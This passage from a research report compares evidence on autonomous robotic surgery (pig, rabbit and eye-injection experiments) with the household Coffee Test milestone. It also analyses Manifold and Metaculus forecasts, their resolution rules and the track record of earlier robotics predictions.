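Other groups have worked on living animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that its system had held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. A surgeon's assistant might do these tasks, which need much less judgement than deciding where to cut. The system had learned by trial and error in simulation. *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026) describes a task shared by a person and a robot. The person uses one instrument to indicate a place on the bowel, and the robot grasps it with another. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, in a study whose settings included a plastic model, dead tissue and a living body.

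The boldest claim comes from a company, Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, which announced that its Toumai robot had operated on the gallbladder of a living 30-kilogram pig on December 24, 2025. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig without any human* says the robot did "nearly the entire procedure" by itself, including clamping and cutting the bile duct. According to Quast, the company trained the robot's AI model on 23,000 recorded operations, and the robot got 88% of the steps right on the first attempt and completed the rest "with minimal correction".

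If this is accurate, Toumai performed more of a gallbladder removal than SRT-H did, and in a living animal. But the experiment used only one pig, and Quast found no peer-reviewed paper about it. It is also unclear how much help "minimal correction" involved, or whether a person gave it. A detailed account of each step could settle this, but until there is one, the experiment is weaker evidence than SRT-H's eight trials, even though the task was harder.

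Quast describes ARISE, a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that gives injections inside the eye. In results published in January 2026, it succeeded in every trial on pig eyes and in living animals, with positioning errors about 80% smaller than those of people working by hand. The injections require extreme precision, but the robot has to reach a point rather than separate tissue.

### An appendectomy on rabbits

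In a September 2026 preprint, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul describe a robot that removed the appendix from living rabbits.

Because training data for appendectomies is scarce, Yee and colleagues built a small sensor unit that fits on the shaft of a normal laparoscopic instrument, outside the patient. An instrument in a port can only tilt in two directions, turn, and slide in or out. A motion sensor measures the angles, a sensor that times reflected light measures the distance to the port, and a magnetic sensor measures how far the jaws are open. The surgeon can operate as usual while a computer records the movements.

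In the first version of the unit, the sensors' angle readings arrived about 25 milliseconds late and their depth readings about 349 milliseconds late. A program trained on this data would learn to pair each angle of the instrument with its depth from about a third of a second earlier. The researchers measured and corrected for each delay. In a simulator, this raised the share of attempts in which the robot lifted the appendix without a safety violation from 19% to 81%.

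The program trained without this correction had matched the recorded movements slightly better. The researchers also found that some designs that imitated the recordings more closely were more likely to push dangerously hard on the tissue or the port. They therefore compared 31 designs by having each one attempt to operate 16 times in the simulator. One of these, a vision-language-action model for medical robots called GR00T-H, never closed the robot's jaws on the tissue.

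For the final version, the team recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, a total of 135 minutes. It then tested the robot on four other rabbits. A surgeon put the instruments in place and handed over control. The robot gripped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and cut with an electric current. It completed the job in three rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and a safety program stopped it before the learned program could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

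The surgeon also pressed a key to move the robot from one phase to the next. The team had wanted a second program to do this from the video, but with the camera used in the living rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the four phases would have. Yee and colleagues write that they "do not claim full autonomy". The robot controlled the movements, but the surgeon decided when to start cutting, which is probably the decision that matters most for safety.

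This was still a remarkable result, because the robot learned from a surgeon's ordinary instruments and then cut living tissue, but it is limited as evidence about human appendectomies. The rabbits were presumably healthy, so the robot didn't have to free an inflamed appendix that had stuck to the bowel. The robot's four phases include no separate step for closing the base of the appendix with a loop, stapler or clips. Its longest run lasted 34 seconds, while a typical operation on a person takes nearly an hour. Three successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 25%, using the same kind of calculation as for SRT-H. Excluding the fourth rabbit, on the grounds that the learned program never got to act, raises that bound only to 37%.

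The experiment also gives some evidence of how much a robot can learn from dead tissue. Yee and colleagues tried training the program on 533 recordings from dead rabbits before training it on recordings from living ones. This helped when they used only a quarter of the living-animal data. When they used all of it, the error was almost the same with the extra training (1.157) as without it (1.173). SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations all came from dead pigs, so Krieger's group may need a large new set of demonstrations on living pigs. However, the rabbit result is only one case, and the two sets of recordings came from different versions of the sensor unit.

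| Experiment | Subjects | What the robot did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | Four living pigs | Stitched two ends of intestine together | Approved the plan |
| SRT-H, 2025 | Gallbladders from eight dead pigs | Clipped and cut the duct and artery | Exposed both tubes, loaded clips, changed instruments |
| Toumai, 2025 (company's claim) | One living pig | Nearly all of a gallbladder removal | Unclear |
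| Rabbit appendectomy, 2026 | Four living rabbits | Gripped, lifted and cut the appendix in three of them | Placed the instruments, chose each phase |

By early October 2026, no team had published an account of a robot removing a human appendix or gallbladder on its own. The closest systems in human patients do much less on their own. Krieger mentioned a recently FDA-cleared system that moves the camera by itself during an operation while the surgeon controls the instruments. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes a first human trial of Horizon Surgical's cataract robot, in which AI identified the tissues in the eye and helped guide the arms, but a surgeon operated.

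### Operations that machines already perform on people

For years, some machines have cut human tissue without a person steering them. If that is all "autonomous surgery" means, the first autonomous operation on a human took place long ago. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) reports that most work on autonomy has gone into "structured interventions", which include bone surgery, laser vision correction, needle-based procedures and focused radiation.

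In laser eye surgery, the surgeon measures the eye beforehand, and a computer calculates how much tissue to remove from each point of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The laser then delivers thousands of pulses in the calculated pattern. A camera tracks the eye, and if it moves, the machine shifts the beam or stops. The cornea is on the outside of the body and contains no blood vessels that could bleed and hide the target. The laser doesn't have to hold anything, and each pulse removes a predictable amount of tissue.

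Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made the day before is still correct. Surgeons can fix markers to the bone, and when the leg moves, the robot moves its plan by the same amount. Researchers want these robots to adapt more during the operation. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes a program for knee replacements that generates the cutting movements from several kinds of data and can adjust them during surgery.

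Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, is the most interesting case to compare with an appendectomy because it removes soft tissue. A surgeon marks the tissue on an ultrasound image, and the robot removes it with a jet of water. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* cites it as an operation that a robot can complete by itself once people have done the planning. The robot does not have to decide which tissue to remove, grip or pull tissue, or separate one organ from another.

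*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, begins by distinguishing "automatic" from "autonomous" behaviour. A laser that follows a calculated pattern is largely automatic, much like a machine tool. An autonomous robot has to decide what to do based on what it finds. The distinction isn't sharp, since a laser that follows a moving eye also responds to what its camera detects, but it has much less to decide.

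Very little of this advance planning is possible with an appendix. A scan can show roughly where it lies, but the gas, the tilt of the table and the first pull of an instrument all move it, and every cut changes the shape of the remaining tissue. Removing tumours from soft organs poses a similar problem, and the partial nephrectomy paper found that most autonomous systems for this task had not gone beyond the first surface cut.

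## When forecasters expect the milestones, and how their questions are worded

Most of the public forecasts about the two milestones come from two websites, Manifold and Metaculus. On Manifold, people trade shares in the answer to a question. A YES share pays one unit of the site's currency if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.73 amounts to a forecast of 73%. Metaculus users enter their own probabilities or dates, and the site combines them into a single forecast. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from both sites.

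A judge decides each forecasting question using its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as a yes. A forecast is therefore the probability that the judge will say yes, which can differ a lot from the probability that a robot will make coffee in a stranger's home.

### The rules of the Coffee Test markets

Manifold has several Coffee Test markets whose rules differ only in the deadline. The robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen, recognise and use the equipment and ingredients, follow the steps in a sensible order and produce a properly prepared cup of coffee within 20 minutes. Someone must publish a report on the robot's design, capabilities and performance, including the time it took. A peer-reviewed journal or a "relevant" media outlet must also report the findings, but the rules don't require an independent witness.

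One success appears to be enough, and the rules set no limit on failed attempts. However, the robot must show that it can adjust to "variations in coffee-making equipment", which is hard to do with a single cup. A strict judge could therefore insist on tests in several homes. One Manifold trader hoped for this, because a robot that can only work an automatic machine with ground coffee might not recognise a French press or hand grinder.

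The 20-minute limit is tight for a robot. One reader of philh's experiment guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar flat. Robots are usually three to ten times slower than people, so the same job would take a robot between 21 and 70 minutes. Physical Intelligence's robot made an espresso in under 200 seconds, but it didn't have to look for anything. A company trying to pass could improve its chances by choosing a small, tidy flat, which the rules allow.

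Suppose a company takes its robot to a rented flat it has never seen. The robot finds the kitchen after five minutes and stops in front of a row of closed cupboards. An employee says, "Try the one next to the fridge." The robot finds the coffee there and serves a good cup 23 minutes after entering the flat. The company publishes a full report, and a technology website covers it.

| Rule | Strict reading | Loose reading |
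|---|---|---|
| No more than 20 minutes | Fail: 23 minutes from the front door | Pass: 18 minutes from the kitchen door |
| Autonomy | Fail: an employee told the robot where to look | Pass: nobody touched or steered it |
| Variations in equipment | Fail: the robot used one machine in one flat | Pass: the machine was new to the robot |
| Public report and press coverage | Pass | Pass |

The rules don't define when the clock starts, and they use the word "autonomously" only in the clause about moving through the home, so the loose reading is possible. But a fail is probably the fairer verdict, because the robot's first task is to enter the home, and the clock would naturally start at the front door.

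The run would fail the Wozniak Test of 2009 because the company rented the flat, so there was no independent householder. The 23 minutes would not matter, because that test has no time limit, and the hint would have been allowed if the robot had asked for it.

### A market on whether a human will pass

The Coffee Test markets have inspired a parody on Manifold, *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's…*, with a deadline at the start of 2040. Its author copied the rules and replaced the robot with a human. The market resolves yes only if someone publishes a report on "the human's design, capabilities, and performance" while making coffee, and a journal or news outlet covers it. In July 2025, the market stood at 76%, with 23 traders.

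Some of the remaining 24% is surely part of the joke. Even so, the market isolates something that the robot markets mix together. The chance of a yes is a product of three probabilities:

P(yes) = P(success) × P(proof, given success) × P(favourable verdict, given proof)

People often make coffee in unfamiliar homes, so a human's probability of success is almost 1. If traders took the parody seriously, 76% would be their estimate of the other two probabilities multiplied together. Anyone could raise that figure toward 100% by making coffee in a stranger's house, writing a report about it and persuading a local newspaper to cover it.

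The price may also be low because traders have to wait years to be paid. A trader who pays 0.76 in July 2025 and receives 1 at the end of 2039 earns about 1.9% a year, and could probably do better in another market. The same effect lowers the price of a contract on any likely event with a distant deadline, including a robot passing the Coffee Test.

In April 2025, Manifold put the chance that a robot would pass before 2040 at 91%, and the parody market, which asks the same about a person, stood at 73%. The gap is sensible if the only question is whether there will be proof. The company that builds the first coffee-making robot will want publicity and will easily get it, whereas nobody writes reports on people making coffee. The proof requirement therefore probably lowers the robot forecasts only slightly. It matters more if a robot first succeeds without publicity in a customer's home, where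 nobody is timing it.

### What the Coffee Test forecasts imply

The table lists the forecasts by deadline, with the date of each figure. AI Digest's event and deadlines match Manifold's, so its figures are probably copies of the Manifold prices.

| Deadline | Chance of a pass | Traders | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 56% | 18 | November 2025 | Manifold |
| End of 2028 | 73% | 22 | May 2026 | Manifold |
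| End of 2028 | 81% | Not given | June 2026 | AI Digest |
| End of 2029 | 80% | 14 | April 2025 | Manifold |
| End of 2029 | 83% | Not given | June 2026 | AI Digest |
| End of 2034 | 92% | 8 | January 2025 | Manifold |
| End of 2039 | 91% | Not given | April 2025 | Manifold |

The forecast for the end of 2028 rose by 25 percentage points in under eight months. Comments on the Manifold market suggest some possible reasons. One trader, who had bought 50 units' worth of YES shares, posted a video of a newly launched product and thought a robot would pass in 2026. A later commenter complained that the product's maker was still collecting training data in its first customers' homes. A commenter also cited SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays in virtual 3D worlds, as a reason to expect success. SIMA 2 is relevant to finding a kitchen, but it provides little evidence that a robot could get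 a paper filter out of its box.

The 81% and 83% in June 2026 also imply something odd about 2029. AI Digest last updated its figures on June 26, two and a half years before the end of 2028. If h is the chance that a robot passes in any given year, and h stays the same throughout, then

(1 − h)^2.5 = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so h ≈ 0.48.

The forecast for the end of 2029 adds only two percentage points. If no robot has passed by the start of 2029, which has a probability of 19%, the chance that one passes during that year is

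(0.83 − 0.81) ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.11.

The yearly chance would therefore fall from 48% to 11%, even though the robots would have had another two and a half years of development. If it stayed at 48%, the forecast for the end of 2029 would be about 90%.

A forecaster could hold both views without contradiction. The forecaster might think there is a 76% chance that the problem is nearly solved, in which case a robot has a 90% chance of passing each year, and a 24% chance that it is much harder, in which case the yearly chance is 10%. These assumptions give about an 81% chance of success by the end of 2028 and 83% by the end of 2029. If no robot had passed by 2029, the forecaster would be almost certain that the problem was the harder kind. But the same assumptions also give a 71% chance of success by the middle of 2027, which seems far too high given that no robot is known to have entered a home and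 carried a hot drink through it.

Thin trading explains the numbers better. The two markets have the same rules apart from the date, so a difference in criteria can't be the reason. In November 2025, the mismatch was also in the opposite direction. The market for the end of 2028 stood at 56%, while the last recorded price for the end of 2029 was 80%. These prices imply a 23% chance each year through 2028 and a 55% chance in 2029. A Manifold trader asked in the comments why the jump was so big. Traders seem to have later raised the price in one market and mostly left the other alone.

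A third market shows a similar problem. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created that is capable of…* put the chance at 38% for 2025 to 2027 and 33% for 2028 to 2030, or 71% by the end of 2030. Three months earlier, the market with the deadline at the end of 2029 had stood at 80%. Unless traders had become more pessimistic in between, they gave robots a lower chance of succeeding with an extra year to do it. The market also has no option for years after 2050, so traders who expect the first success later than that can't bet on it, which if anything makes 71% too high.

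Traders could make a small profit from the mismatch of June 2026. A YES share for the end of 2029 costs 0.83 and a NO share for the end of 2028 costs 0.19, or 1.02 together. The pair pays 2 if a robot first passes during 2029, and 1 otherwise. If the yearly chance of a first pass is a steady 48%, the probability that it happens during 2029 is about 9%, so the expected payout is 1.09, a gain of 7% after three and a half years.

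Manifold's main currency is play money that nobody can cash out, which makes the gain even less tempting, though some markets have a version with cash prizes. Play-money forecasts still have some value, because many people enjoy being right in public. But in a market with 22 traders, one enthusiast can move the price, and nobody has a strong reason to move it back.

Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. This is a claim about calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The figure is an average over many markets, so good results on elections and sports would be little evidence that the site is accurate about the first robot to do something. AI Digest warns readers not to treat the specific months or years in its timeline as definitive. The Coffee Test prices are good evidence that some interested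 people expect a pass by about 2030, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 2028 from 2029.

### Questions that require more than one cup

In *The robot coffee test*, an article for investors, Gunz (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2034 for a stricter version of the test. The robot must make coffee without any mistakes in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. Gunz doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so this figure deserves little weight by itself. The wording alone could explain a lot of the gap with Manifold. A robot that succeeds in 60% of homes has a 60% chance of passing a test in one home but only a 22% chance in three homes in a row.

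Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Coffee Test market that the parody imitates, also posed a much harder question on Metaculus, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. To count as a competent cook before 2030, a robot must prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three kitchens that were not in its training data, and fail no more than 1% of the time. Manifold's copy of the question defines a failure as anything that stops the robot from making the intended dish in an edible and familiar form.

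The 1% limit is hard to test with so few dishes. If the robot cooks each of the twenty dishes once in each kitchen, it makes 60 dishes, and a single failure is already a rate of 1.7%. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% would complete all 60 without a failure only 55% of the time. If a company cooked only the minimum of twenty dishes, a robot that fails 5% of the time, well above the limit, would still have a 36% chance of passing without a failure.

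In July 2025, 302 Metaculus forecasters gave the cook a 26% chance, almost unchanged from 27% in October 2024. Forecasters disagreed widely, however, and Metaculus' figures for December 2024 give a range of 12% to 54% around the median. They also gave this physical task a much lower chance than two software tasks with the same deadline. In October 2024, the Metaculus forecasts were 83% for turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check and 88% for reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.

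Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* had 599 traders by July 2025, the most of the household questions. They gave a 52% chance that someone would develop a robot before 2030 that does household chores in general with high reliability. Such a robot could probably make coffee too, so the general question should have a lower probability than the Coffee Test question with the same deadline, and it did. The 52% is also more trustworthy than the Coffee Test question's 80%, which came from only 14 traders.

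In November 2025, traders were still discussing what such a robot could reasonably cost. One Manifold trader suggested it should cost no more than hiring people to do the same work for five years, and expected suppliers to rent robots to restaurants and shopping centres before households. If that is right, a robot able to make coffee in a stranger's home could spend its first years in commercial kitchens, and the Coffee Test would depend on whether anyone tried the robot in a house.

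Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…* concerns a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. The forecast rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, when 112 people had contributed. The Coffee Test forecast rose similarly, but one reason forecasters gave for this question was that many robots already cost less than $20,000. A cheap robot that can learn something from a video might still perform very badly in an unfamiliar kitchen.

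Other forecasts measure adoption. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. AI Digest lists an 84% chance that robots will fold laundry for consumers by January 2031 and a 40% chance that humanoids will be commonplace in the United States by then. Unlike the coffee test, folding laundry doesn't require searching a stranger's home, and a company could offer it using a fixed pair of robot arms in a laundrette.

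The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, included coffee-making in a scenario for its panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the scenario. In it, household robots can make a cup of coffee, and AI can write respectable short stories and book family holidays but still can't drive a car everywhere without human help. This appears to be the institute's scenario for slow progress, which would mean that the institute considered a coffee-making robot a modest achievement. The panel's answers can't serve as a forecast for the Coffee Test, because an expert could find the scenario as a whole fairly realistic without believing the part about robots.

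### Forecasts for autonomous surgery

None of the forecast questions below mentions an appendectomy. The closest ones cover surgery of any kind, and differences in their wording could change the answer.

Metaculus' *When will the first fully autonomous surgery or procedure be performed* (2023) is about the first such operation on a human. Manifold's *Will surgical robots perform more than 75% of a surgical procedure* covers operations on human patients before 2030. AI Digest's entry covers surgery that a robot completes without human intervention.

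| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully autonomous surgery or procedure on a human | Median July 2032, middle half February 2029 to February 2037 | 49 | June 2025 | Metaculus |
| Robot does 75% of an operation on a human before 2030 | 32% | 35 | June 2025, unchanged in July | Manifold |
| Robot completes surgery with no human intervention by January 2030 | 45% | Not given | June 2026 | AI Digest |

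The two forecasts from 2025 agree more closely than the Coffee Test markets do. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by February 2029 and 50% by July 2032. A straight line between those points gives about 32% at the start of 2030, the same as the Manifold price. The match may be partly luck, since the questions differ and a straight line is only a rough approximation. The Metaculus forecasters were very unsure. The middle half of their forecast covers eight years, and they gave a 2% chance of a date after 2049.

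The 45% forecast is a year newer. During that year, Shanghai MicroPort MedBot claimed that its robot had done nearly all of a gallbladder removal on a living pig, and forecasters may have taken this into account. The higher figure is otherwise surprising, because AI Digest's "no human intervention" rule sounds harder to meet than the 75% rule. If a surgeon took over the instruments for five minutes to stop a bleed, the operation could still meet the 75% rule but would fail AI Digest's.

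Manifold's 75% question has the most detailed rules. The robot must use a closed-loop system, meaning it adjusts its movements in response to what its sensors detect. A surgeon may stand by to take over. The team must have ethical and regulatory oversight and report the case in a medical journal or at a medical society's conference. The rules exclude procedures that robots already perform partly by themselves, including laser eye surgery, drilling into bone and operations through an endoscope in the urinary tract. Without these exclusions, someone could argue that the answer had been yes for years.

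One condition is badly worded. It allows any surgery "during a preclinical study", but preclinical normally means before any testing on people, and the question requires a human patient. The author probably meant an early trial. A judge would most likely overlook the mistake, but a trader who was about to lose might object to it.

The way the rules measure 75% is a bigger problem, because a robot could pass by working more slowly. The rules give the example of an operation with four steps of equal length, of which the robot does three. Real steps take different amounts of time, so a judge would probably go by the clock. If people spend 15 minutes of a 55-minute appendectomy putting in the ports and stitching the skin, and the robot does the other 40 minutes, the robot's share is 73% and the answer is no. If the robot took 41% longer to do the same work, as the Johns Hopkins robot did in a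 comparison with one surgeon, its part would take 56 minutes, its share would rise to 79%, and the answer would be yes.

The best-known form of the milestone could exactly match the question's 75% threshold. If people make the incisions and close them, the robot does six of the eight steps of an appendectomy, or 75%. The title requires "more than 75%", but the rules count anything under 75% as a no and three steps out of four as meeting the standard.

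The Metaculus title has the opposite weakness, because "surgery or procedure" is very broad. It covers a robot drawing blood or a laser reshaping the cornea. If forecasters had such procedures in mind, the July 2032 median tells us less about when a robot will perform an appendectomy. Most of them presumably meant something harder, since they put the event years in the future.

These forecasts can still put an upper limit on the probability a reasonable person should give the appendectomy. An autonomous appendectomy would normally satisfy all the surgery questions, but so would a gallbladder removal, which more research groups are working on. The chance of an autonomous appendectomy before 2030 should therefore be lower than the chance of any autonomous operation. For example, suppose someone accepts 32% for surgery in general and thinks that, if any autonomous operations are performed by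 then, there is a one in four chance that an appendectomy will be among them. They should put the appendectomy at 8%. The one in four is only an illustration, and nobody has published an estimate of it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted replied. The questions covered single abilities such as folding laundry, whole occupations such as surgeon, and outperforming people at every task. The respondents expected 20 of the survey's 32 milestones to become feasible within ten years.

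The occupation question is much broader than the appendectomy milestone. A robot that outperforms surgeons has to choose between operations and handle complications better than they do, whereas the appendectomy milestone requires one success in one patient. Folding laundry is a closer match for the Coffee Test. Neither forecast came from specialists in the task, since the survey selected people for their work on machine learning.

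The answers were very sensitive to wording. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the average respondent gave "full automation of labor" a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, but expected machines that outperform people at all tasks much sooner. The two milestones are not identical, because employers might keep human workers for reasons other than performance, but machines that are better at every task could also do every job. This gap is a reason not to compare forecasts for a robot surgeon with forecasts for a robot that can perform an operation.

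Ten years have passed since the survey, so some of its forecasts can be checked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists the answers for two manual tasks. The 25 people asked about assembling IKEA furniture gave a median probability of 50% within five years and 90% within ten. For assembling LEGO, 17 people gave 30% within five years and 60% within ten. But in February 2026, Rivière and Denain still placed furniture assembly in the earliest of their five stages, where robots had completed only fragments of the task.

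The furniture forecast therefore looks too optimistic, but it hasn't clearly failed. The survey asked when a task would be feasible, and a generous judge might accept one careful demonstration with one chair. A single miss also doesn't discredit a group of forecasters, since one in ten events given a 90% chance should fail to happen. The respondents also disagreed. A quarter of them gave the furniture task a chance of 50% or less within ten years, and the average was only 70%.

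The same survey can look impressive when the topic is AI in general. The essayist Scott Alexander wrote in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the AI revolution surprised everyone but the experts in Grace's survey. The experts could have done well at forecasting language tasks and badly at forecasting physical ones, but there are too few forecasts of physical tasks to establish this.

Judges also disagree after the deadline. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* was surprised that someone had judged the milestone of getting high marks for a high-school essay as not yet reached, because writing such essays seemed a central use of ChatGPT. The same commenter planned to count the milestone of explaining one's play in a game as reached, based on a news article about an AI that played the board game Diplomacy. ChatGPT had also explained its moves to the commenter during a game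 of chess, until it began to make impossible ones. People who judge the first coffee-making robot will face similar partial successes, and they may have only a company's report to rely on.

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers had thought him very pessimistic when he made them.

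Several of his predictions concern parts of the Coffee Test. He had expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By January 2026, he knew of no home robot that could navigate a cluttered house and handle even a single step. He did not count small four-legged robots, because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful in a home. He had also expected a demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to just inside the front door no earlier than 2025. Nobody had shown one, and Brooks now doubts that anyone will this decade.

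"No earlier than" is a forgiving form of prediction, because it is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks did well by this standard partly because he mostly predicted delay. His judgement that progress was slower than he had hoped is more informative. He is sceptical of robots with legs, and he has a commercial interest in the debate because his company makes wheeled robots that move goods.

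A robot could still pass the Coffee Test before 2029 without contradicting Brooks. Manifold's rules let the team choose a flat without steps, and one success there would fall far short of showing that a robot can get around almost any home. Brooks also expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. But a robot can make coffee with a simple gripper if the coffee machine is easy to use.

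Brooks uses "hemming and hawing" for cases where a technology appears to have arrived but people still help behind the scenes. His main example from 2025 is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco that December, many of its cars stopped and blocked junctions. Brooks quotes the company's explanation that the cars sometimes request a confirmation check at dark signals, and that these requests had piled up. He takes this to mean that people had to look at the camera images and tell the cars what to do. A coffee robot might similarly rely on a remote worker to tell it whether a jar contains coffee or cocoa. Manifold's rules don't settle whether a robot that had this help but made all its own movements would pass.

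Older forecasts for household robots relied heavily on cheaper electronics. AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, part of a long-term study of AI at Stanford University, acknowledged that robots had spread slowly in homes but cited signs that this would change within fifteen years. One reason it gave was that phone-chip makers had begun selling small modules more powerful than the supercomputers of less than a decade earlier. The chips arrived, but today's home robots still have trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, so computing power was probably not the main obstacle.

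Forecasts about robots can also be too pessimistic. The annual State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. In *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, its forecasters admit that funding instead roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. They still consider their doubts about the product reasonable, but investors were paying for the possibility that AI models would make robots far more versatile. The money will pay for many more attempts in kitchens, but it isn't evidence that the robots can do more.

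## Whether the milestones measure progress in AI

Most people who forecast the two milestones are interested in them mainly as signs of how capable AI has become. How much a first success or another ten years of failure would show about AI depends on what else could explain the result. A robot that can do only one task might succeed, while a clumsy gripper or a cautious ethics committee could prevent success even if the AI were capable.

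### Events that anyone can recognise

People who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) have trouble agreeing on whether it has already arrived. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk that AI could take over the world, made this complaint in January 2026, after a commentator claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Readers interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently, so Cotra prefers to forecast events that people can picture. Making a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen is such an event. Traders may argue about when the clock starts, but probably not about whether the cup contains coffee.

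But recognising an event is easier than judging what it means. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's record. A year earlier, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) contrasts such feats with a remark by Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". People admire acrobatics because they would find them difficult, yet a robot may struggle to pick up a Coke can. The head of another robotics company said that dancing is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas a can may dent or roll away. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports a similar warning from an investor at a conference.

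This is partly an argument for the Coffee Test. People who watch a robot do a backflip have to guess how useful it would be, and usually guess too high, whereas anyone handed a cup of coffee can see that the robot has done something useful. The appendectomy is more likely to mislead because surgeons train for years. A headline about a robot surgeon would suggest a machine with a surgeon's general competence, even if the robot could perform only one operation.

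### Whether a narrow machine could pass

A language model may have seen a test question, or one much like it, during training, but a robotics company can't train its robot in advance on the inside of a stranger's cupboard. Benjie Holson, who designed a contest of household tasks called the Humanoid Olympics, told Scientific American that even an impressive robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He thought each step toward generalization took about ten times as much data. The head of the robotics company Generalist told Understanding AI that his company had basically solved the problem of new surroundings, but that new objects could still be difficult. For example, a robot might learn to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then be given one with buckles. Coffee machines also vary, with lids that lift, slide or twist.

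A company could still pass with a robot that only makes coffee. It could train the robot on demonstrations recorded with the fifty most popular machines in a few hundred kitchens, and the robot might then succeed in most homes. Adams and colleagues expected the cost to discourage this, but they were thinking of hand-scripted movements, and demonstrations are cheaper. Holson similarly wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that a robot that can fold clothes may seem as if it can do anything, but it can't. Businesses also use robots for narrow tasks. Understanding AI describes one in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to move a box from a shelf to a chute and needed five minutes of training for every new product.

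A good reply to this objection is that specialised skills now seem to depend on general training. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at Holson's contest, for which it trained its general model further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. Its robots did 10 of the 15 tasks, or 11 counting orange peeling, where they broke the rules by using a tool. On average, they succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The company also trained a standard vision-language model, which had no earlier training on robots, on the same task-specific data. That model never succeeded and got only 9% of the way through a task on average. A company that trained a coffee robot this way would therefore probably have a model that could learn other chores too.

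Newer models may need even less task-specific data. Physical Intelligence reports that a later model, π0.7, operated kitchen appliances without any demonstrations of those tasks, although the robot received spoken or written coaching. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* attributes this to recombining skills from training. In August 2026, Generalist announced that its model could do a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. The companies are describing their own products, but if their claims are accurate, a team would have much less reason to build a robot that can only make coffee.

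To check whether a robot can do more than make coffee, the householder could then ask it for tea and toast, without giving its team time to train it further. A robot with general household skills should at least make a reasonable start.

The appendectomy has no comparable safeguard. A team could train its robot only on appendectomies, design every instrument for that operation and still reach the milestone. The robot would have to cope with differences between patients, but only within a small region of the body that its makers had studied for years. The operation is therefore a much weaker test of general ability than the Coffee Test. It is valuable because it requires precision and because people must trust the robot a great deal before they let it start.

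### Physical work and the economy

The two milestones also draw attention to physical work, which discussions of AI tend to neglect. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that billions of people do physical work, and that a robot able to replace them at a fraction of the cost would face nearly unlimited demand. A robot that could make coffee in any home would have some of the skills that cleaners, care workers and hotel staff need.

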